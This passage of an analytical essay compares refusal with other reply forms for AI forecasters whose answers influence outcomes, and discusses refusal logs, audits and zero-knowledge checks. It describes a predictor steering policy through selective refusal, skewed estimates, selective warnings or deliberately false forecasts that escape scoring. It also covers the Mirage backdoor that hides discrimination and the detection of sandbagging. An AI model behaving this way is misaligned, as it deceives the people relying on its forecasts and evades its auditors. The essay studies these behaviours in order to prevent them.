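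Forced answers do little to protect an individual decision. The committee would need both missing answers to change its decision, and with a 20% share it would receive both only 4% of the time. Even with a 50% share, it would receive both only a quarter of the time.

Forcing answers at random also releases some that an honest rule withheld for good reason. The operator should therefore list exempt topics, such as nerve agent recipes, in advance. Exemptions should not depend on the Predictor's own harm estimates, because a predictor could then escape the audit by exaggerating the harm further. The random choice must come from outside the Predictor. The operator should also not label forced answers, since readers could then tell that the Predictor would have refused.

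### A public refusal log

The log should list each refused question with its date, the version of the refusal rule, the type of asker, any decision due soon and the code for the sealed answer. It should also give the number of questions the predictor answered in each category, so that an auditor can calculate the refusal rate. The type of asker and the upcoming decision would help the auditor notice refusals that cluster among swing voters or just before a vote.

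An operator could hide a pattern by leaving entries out of the log. If the operator numbered every question in sequence and gave each asker a receipt with the number, askers could check that the log includes their question.

DreamLedger fixes each prediction, and the test for whether it came true, before the outcome is known. It excludes outcomes that it cannot fairly attribute to the prediction, and reports how many. In one set of trials with a real robot arm, Li and colleagues could reconstruct all 1,062 uses of a prediction from the log. A refusal log also needs to specify in advance how each question will be resolved, or the operator could reinterpret awkward cases later.

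Publishing the log helps askers and lobbyists draw inferences from refusals. To limit this, the operator can withhold sensitive entries from the public until after the decision while giving an auditor the full version immediately.

The auditor also has to know that the logged system is the one users reach. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a statistical method from educational testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. It found that strictness in refusing was a measurable trait, distinct from truthfulness. The method could also detect when a provider had changed the model behind a service, and when a model made naive attempts to underperform on purpose. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough, so an auditor could repeat such a check every week.

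### Cryptographic checks on abstention

The operator may refuse to show an auditor the Predictor's internal workings, and may also have something to hide. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for systems that abstain when they are uncertain. In its example, a lender wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them, so it trains its model to be uncertain about them. The model's cautious abstentions then send those applicants into a slow review.

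Researchers built an attack called Mirage that lowers a model's confidence in its predictions for a chosen group. In a test on loan data, the group was people under 35 with poor credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of the cases. Overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the attack.

The attack leaves a trace because it makes the model underconfident. For example, the model may be right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 60%. Confidential Guardian checks for this by sorting test cases by stated confidence and comparing that confidence with the model's accuracy in each group. In the loan test, the gap was about 11 percentage points in the group that Mirage had targeted.

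The provider runs this check with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The auditor learns whether every gap is below an agreed limit and can be sure that the provider ran the committed model faithfully, but learns nothing else about the model.

The check works only if the test cases include enough of the people the provider targeted. Underconfidence can also arise without any intent to mislead, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate. Computing time is another limit. The proof took about 0.4 seconds per case for the small loan model but an estimated 333 seconds per image for a larger model that predicted people's ages. At that rate, 1,000 images would take almost four days, and modern language models are far larger.

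Scientist AI abstains because of predicted harm, so the equivalent of Mirage would be an inflated harm estimate. Checking those estimates requires cases where someone released the answer and observed the result. For answers that the Guardrail would block, such cases exist only when the system is forced to answer.

A proof could more easily establish that the sealed answer came from the deployed Predictor and that the Scaffold applied its published rule to the Predictor's estimates. This would stop an operator from quietly adding refusals, but it would not show that the estimates were honest. Rabanser and colleagues prove that someone can alter a network's confidence in a chosen region and leave its other outputs unchanged, so the computation can be carried out correctly on a manipulated model.

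## Choosing between refusal and other forms of answer

A designer can reduce the number of refusals an auditor has to check by letting the predictor answer in other ways. It could report a range, describe how the outcome would respond to its answer, predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, use a published criterion to select one self-consistent number, or give an ordinary number with a warning.

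### A range fixed by a rule

Heitzig's sets of probabilities, which stay correct however a reader narrows them down, let the predictor answer without choosing a single number. A fixed rule builds the smallest such set in steps:

1. Estimate the event's chance after a refusal, and put that number in the set.
2. For every selection of numbers from the set, estimate the event's chance if the predictor announced exactly that selection. Add the results to the set.
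3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Mathematicians call the result the least fixed point, because step 2 no longer changes the set and every other set with this property contains it. A least fixed point always exists, but the steps can go on forever. Rounding ranges outward to two decimal places, for example, makes them stop.

For the founder asking about her startup, the set starts with 0.4, her chance after a refusal. Announcing single numbers adds 0.31 and 0.23, as before, and announcing 0.31 and 0.4 together adds 0.27. The set eventually contains every value from 0.1 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.4.

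This minimal answer includes the self-consistent value 0.1 but misses the two optimistic ones, 0.8 and 0.9, because the steps start below the tipping point of 0.8 and can only lead down. Heitzig therefore offers an even-handed version that starts from 0.4 and all three self-consistent values, and gives the range 0.10 to 0.90. Announcing that range leaves her chance at about 0.41, almost the same as after a refusal, but she learns that both success and failure are realistic. The two results are close partly because the model assumes that ambiguity pulls her chance toward 0.4.

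The designer chooses the version before any question arrives, and with either version the predictor neither refuses nor chooses between self-consistent answers. The method also works where no single number is self-consistent. For example, in the variant of the licensing law where low forecasts alarm supporters and high ones make them complacent, the range is 0.2 to 0.8.

For the original licensing law, the minimal range is again 0.2 to 0.4, although Heitzig's theorem about such ranges assumes a continuous reaction function and this one jumps at 0.5. If legislators respond to a range as they would to the numbers in it, they give up on the bill and its chance of passing falls to 0.2. So a rule can halve that chance even if it leaves the predictor no choice.

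The predictor could also use the rule to steer policy, because the rule depends on its estimate of the law's chance after a refusal. If it reports 0.51 for that chance instead of 0.49, the range becomes 0.51 to 0.8 and the law's chance ends at 0.8. A predictor that always answers with a range never refuses, so nobody would see whether that estimate was right.

The even-handed range, 0.2 to 0.8, is the same for any estimate between those two values. Its effect depends on how legislators read it. If they go by the midpoint, 0.5, the law's chance rises to 0.8. If the predictor had put the lower end at 0.19, the midpoint would be 0.495 and the chance would fall to 0.2. Real legislators would respond less mechanically, and the designer would have to find out how they respond.

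A range of probabilities reveals more than a refusal, because lobbyists learn from it that the outcome can be shifted and roughly by how much. But everyone learns this at once, so nobody gains from having studied the refusal rule. A wide range is also hard to prove wrong, since "0.2 to 0.8" is consistent with the law either passing or failing, and it gives little help to an office that would change its plans if the probability crossed 0.5.

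### Showing how the outcome responds

The predictor could instead publish the whole reaction function. A lobbyist could then read off the size of the influence and the exact tipping point. The function also describes only reactions to single forecasts, not reactions to its own publication. For example, sponsors who read that the bill will pass if their colleagues expect it to might organise around that fact and produce a result that appears nowhere in the function. And since the predictor publishes none of the single forecasts, no outcome ever tests its claims about them. This form is better suited to a private reader planning an announcement than to the public.

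A table of forecasts for each policy choice is more useful, because the office may care more about what the law would do than whether it will pass. The predictor can answer that the chance of a serious accident is 0.5% with the law and 1.5% without it. These figures may win votes for the law, but by informing legislators about its effects.

However, the table can undo a refusal. If the predictor also gives the overall chance of an accident, anyone can combine it with the table to calculate the law's chance of passing. An operator who wants to withhold the forecast of the vote therefore has to withhold the overall accident risk too.

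Specifying the action in a forecast removes the forecast's influence on that action's outcome, but the predictor can still steer which action people take, as Hudson's example of options with 50% and 25% chances of success showed. Suppose the predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Honest forecasts have an expected score of −0.69. If the predictor instead gives the better option a 20% chance, people choose the other one, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The false forecast is never scored because nobody tries the option it describes. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with one predictor and a decision-maker who always takes the best-looking option, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike prevents this.

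Under Hudson's zero-sum competition, which scores each predictor relative to the others, a predictor no longer gains from the lie. With two predictors, the decision-maker uses the more favourable forecast for each option. If one predictor forecasts 20% for the better option and the other honestly forecasts 50%, the decision-maker still chooses that option. The dishonest predictor's expected accuracy score is then −0.92 and the honest one's is −0.69, so lying leaves it 0.22 behind. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

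The experiments were small, with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, predictors became more accurate about the actions people took but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving sooner and at a lower level. Competition prevented this and reversed it in predictors that had already learned to manipulate. The proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information, an assumption the experiments relaxed only slightly.

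When the options are vague, a forecast can again influence the outcome it predicts. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit without saying what to order, so a forecast that the meal will disappoint could lead the professor to order something cheap. "Endorse the bill" similarly leaves the timing and wording open. To avoid this, the office can list far more detailed options and narrow the list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other. About ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 options.

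### An answer for a world where nobody reads it

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes how to train a system to give counterfactual answers, which assume that nobody reads them. A random device hides a small share of the answers from everyone, and an automatic process later scores those answers against events. The system gets no reward for answers that people read. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) notes that whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), answers are hidden only in the world model the system uses for planning, so users don't lose any real answers.

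Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies whose profits respond to forecasts. A company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, the counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent answer, which stays correct when published, is 10.5. During training, the error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones.

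Those published errors illustrate Heitzig's objection that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world once someone has read it. The objection is much weaker when the asker wants a warning. The committee asked how likely various accidents are if the rules stay as they are, so it can decide whether to change them. If it acts on an answer of 0.40 and the accident never happens, the forecast has served its purpose. For questions like these, a counterfactual answer is better than a refusal or a self-consistent number, which would already include the effect of the committee's response.

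A counterfactual answer reveals the baseline but nothing about influence. It also leaves little room for steering, because only one answer is correct and the hidden cases test it. If the device hides one answer in 100, however, 1,000 questions provide only ten tests, and each test leaves a user without an answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second system, the first system will forecast a world in which they read the second answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) adds that a system told to assume people ignored its answer may infer a reason, such as a deceptive AI having taken control. The paper suggests using a random number to decide whether people ignore the answer, but concludes that the safest condition is probably a world with no powerful AI, which would make no sense for a question about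 a frontier AI law.

Scientist AI's design avoids the search for a sinister reason behind a reply, because Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to leave its beliefs about the past unchanged when the Scaffold sets the reply by intervention. The design doesn't remove the effects of other forecasters.

### A self-consistent answer picked by published criteria

Scientist AI's Scaffold already handles self-influenced questions by selecting one self-consistent number. The asker gets a usable forecast that remains correct after publication, and cannot tell from the number alone that another answer would also have come true.

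Bengio and colleagues list several acceptable criteria, including past calibration and how closely a number meets the self-consistency condition. For the licensing law, 0.2 and 0.8 both meet that condition exactly, so that criterion can't decide between them. Choosing the number with the lower predicted harm could give either one, depending on which harm is named. Choosing the number closer to the no-question baseline gives 0.2.

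Leaving the choice to an accuracy score is riskier. Oesterheld and colleagues note that on a yes-or-no question, the self-consistent answer that scores best is always either the highest or the lowest, whatever the consequences. They also describe training methods that repeatedly adjust the forecast while treating the world's last response as fixed. These methods don't choose an answer to serve a goal, but the answer they reach depends on where they start. For the licensing law, a forecast that starts at 0.4 ends at 0.2, and one that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.8.

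A published criterion limits steering when the candidate answers lead to clearly different risks. The accident risk is 0.7% after publishing 0.8 and 1.3% after publishing 0.2, so the Predictor would have to make a large error to reverse the choice. If the risks were 1.00% and 1.01%, a tiny error would be enough to reverse the choice and change what happens to the law, and nobody would see what would have happened after the other answer.

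Even an honest choice can be hard to defend. A government office that asks for a forecast and receives 0.8 has, in effect, let the operator's view of accident risk double the law's chance of passing. Publishing the criterion reveals this influence but gives the operator no authority over legislation.

This form of answer fails when no number is self-consistent. In the variant where forecasts defeat themselves, the Scaffold's best forecast is 0.5, which is still off by 0.3.

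### An ordinary answer with a warning

The predictor could also publish its plain estimate and add that the forecast may affect the result. This works well when the estimate is the only self-consistent answer, as in the drift case, where publishing 0.4 leaves the event's chance unchanged.

That assumes the developers did not train the predictor to maximise its score by influencing the outcomes it predicts. A predictor trained that way would publish 0 in the drift case, because doing so lowers the event's probability to 0.16 and the expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.16. Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common in simple simulations of such predictors. With only a general warning, readers would not know whether to adjust the number up or down.

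For the licensing law, attaching a warning to the 0.4 forecast helps only if legislators heed it. The chance stays at 0.4 if they all disregard the forecast, but falls to 0.2 if they ignore the warning. The warning also reveals to lobbyists that the outcome can be changed, which a refusal only suggests. A more precise warning, that publication could move the chance to anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, is equivalent to giving the even-handed range.

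A predictor can also use warnings selectively. Suppose the committee gives half weight to any answer that carries a warning. A predictor that opposes new rules publishes all ten accident risks honestly but attaches warnings to two of the 0.40 answers. The weighted mean is (0.5 + 1.2 + 0.4) / 9 = 0.233, just under the committee's threshold of 0.24. This is easier to correct than selective silence, because the committee can see the numbers and recalculate.

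### The licensing law under each form

The table compares refusal with the five alternatives, two of which have two versions.

| Form of reply | What the office receives | Law's chance afterwards | How a predictor could still steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "noprediction" | 0.4, or 0.55 if it attracts lobbyists | Refuse only some questions |
| Minimal range | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | Misjudge the chance after a refusal |
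| Even-handed range | 0.2 to 0.8 | Depends on how legislators read it | Shift an endpoint |
| Reaction function | 0.2 after a forecast below 0.5, otherwise 0.8 | Unknown | Misstate reactions that nobody will test |
| Forecasts by policy | Accident risk of 0.5% with the law, 1.5% without | Unknown, probably above 0.4 | Misstate the risk of the option not taken |
| Counterfactual answer | 0.4 if nobody reads this | 0.2 if legislators treat it as a forecast, otherwise 0.4 | Very little |
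| Self-consistent answer with the lower accident risk | 0.8 | 0.8 | Misjudge harm when candidates are close |
| Ordinary answer with a warning | 0.4, with a note that it may affect the vote | 0.2 if legislators ignore the note, 0.4 if they set the number aside | Warn about only some answers |

### When refusal is still the best choice

Refusal is the right reply when the information is dangerous in itself. No reply can influence whether a given recipe yields a nerve agent, so Heitzig's range shrinks to the exact answer, and the counterfactual and self-consistent answers are the same as the ordinary one. Every alternative to refusal would therefore reveal the information. The system should decide whether to refuse based on the question's topic, not its answer, so that the refusal doesn't reveal the information too.

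For a self-influenced question, refusal is the best choice only if four conditions hold:

- Any informative reply would move the outcome further than the operator has a right to move it.
- The refusal itself would move it less, for example because it is private and follows a rule that the asker knew in advance.
- The asker can act safely without an answer.
- The refusal does not depend on what the answer would have been, or an auditor can open the sealed answer soon enough to matter.

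A forecast of the vote on the licensing law can meet all four. A single number would probably push the law's chance of passing toward 0.2 or 0.8, while a private refusal under a topic rule would leave it close to 0.4. The office can prepare for both results, and it can still ask for the accident risk with and without the law, preferably from competing predictors.

The committee's accident questions fail the third condition, because the committee will leave the rules alone if no warning arrives. The predictor should give the committee counterfactual answers. The case of the towns below the dam fails the third condition for the same reason. The drift question fails the first condition, since its one correct answer changes nothing, and the predictor can publish that answer with a warning. The founder's question probably fails the first condition too, because the even-handed range barely changes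 her chance and she learns more from it than from silence.
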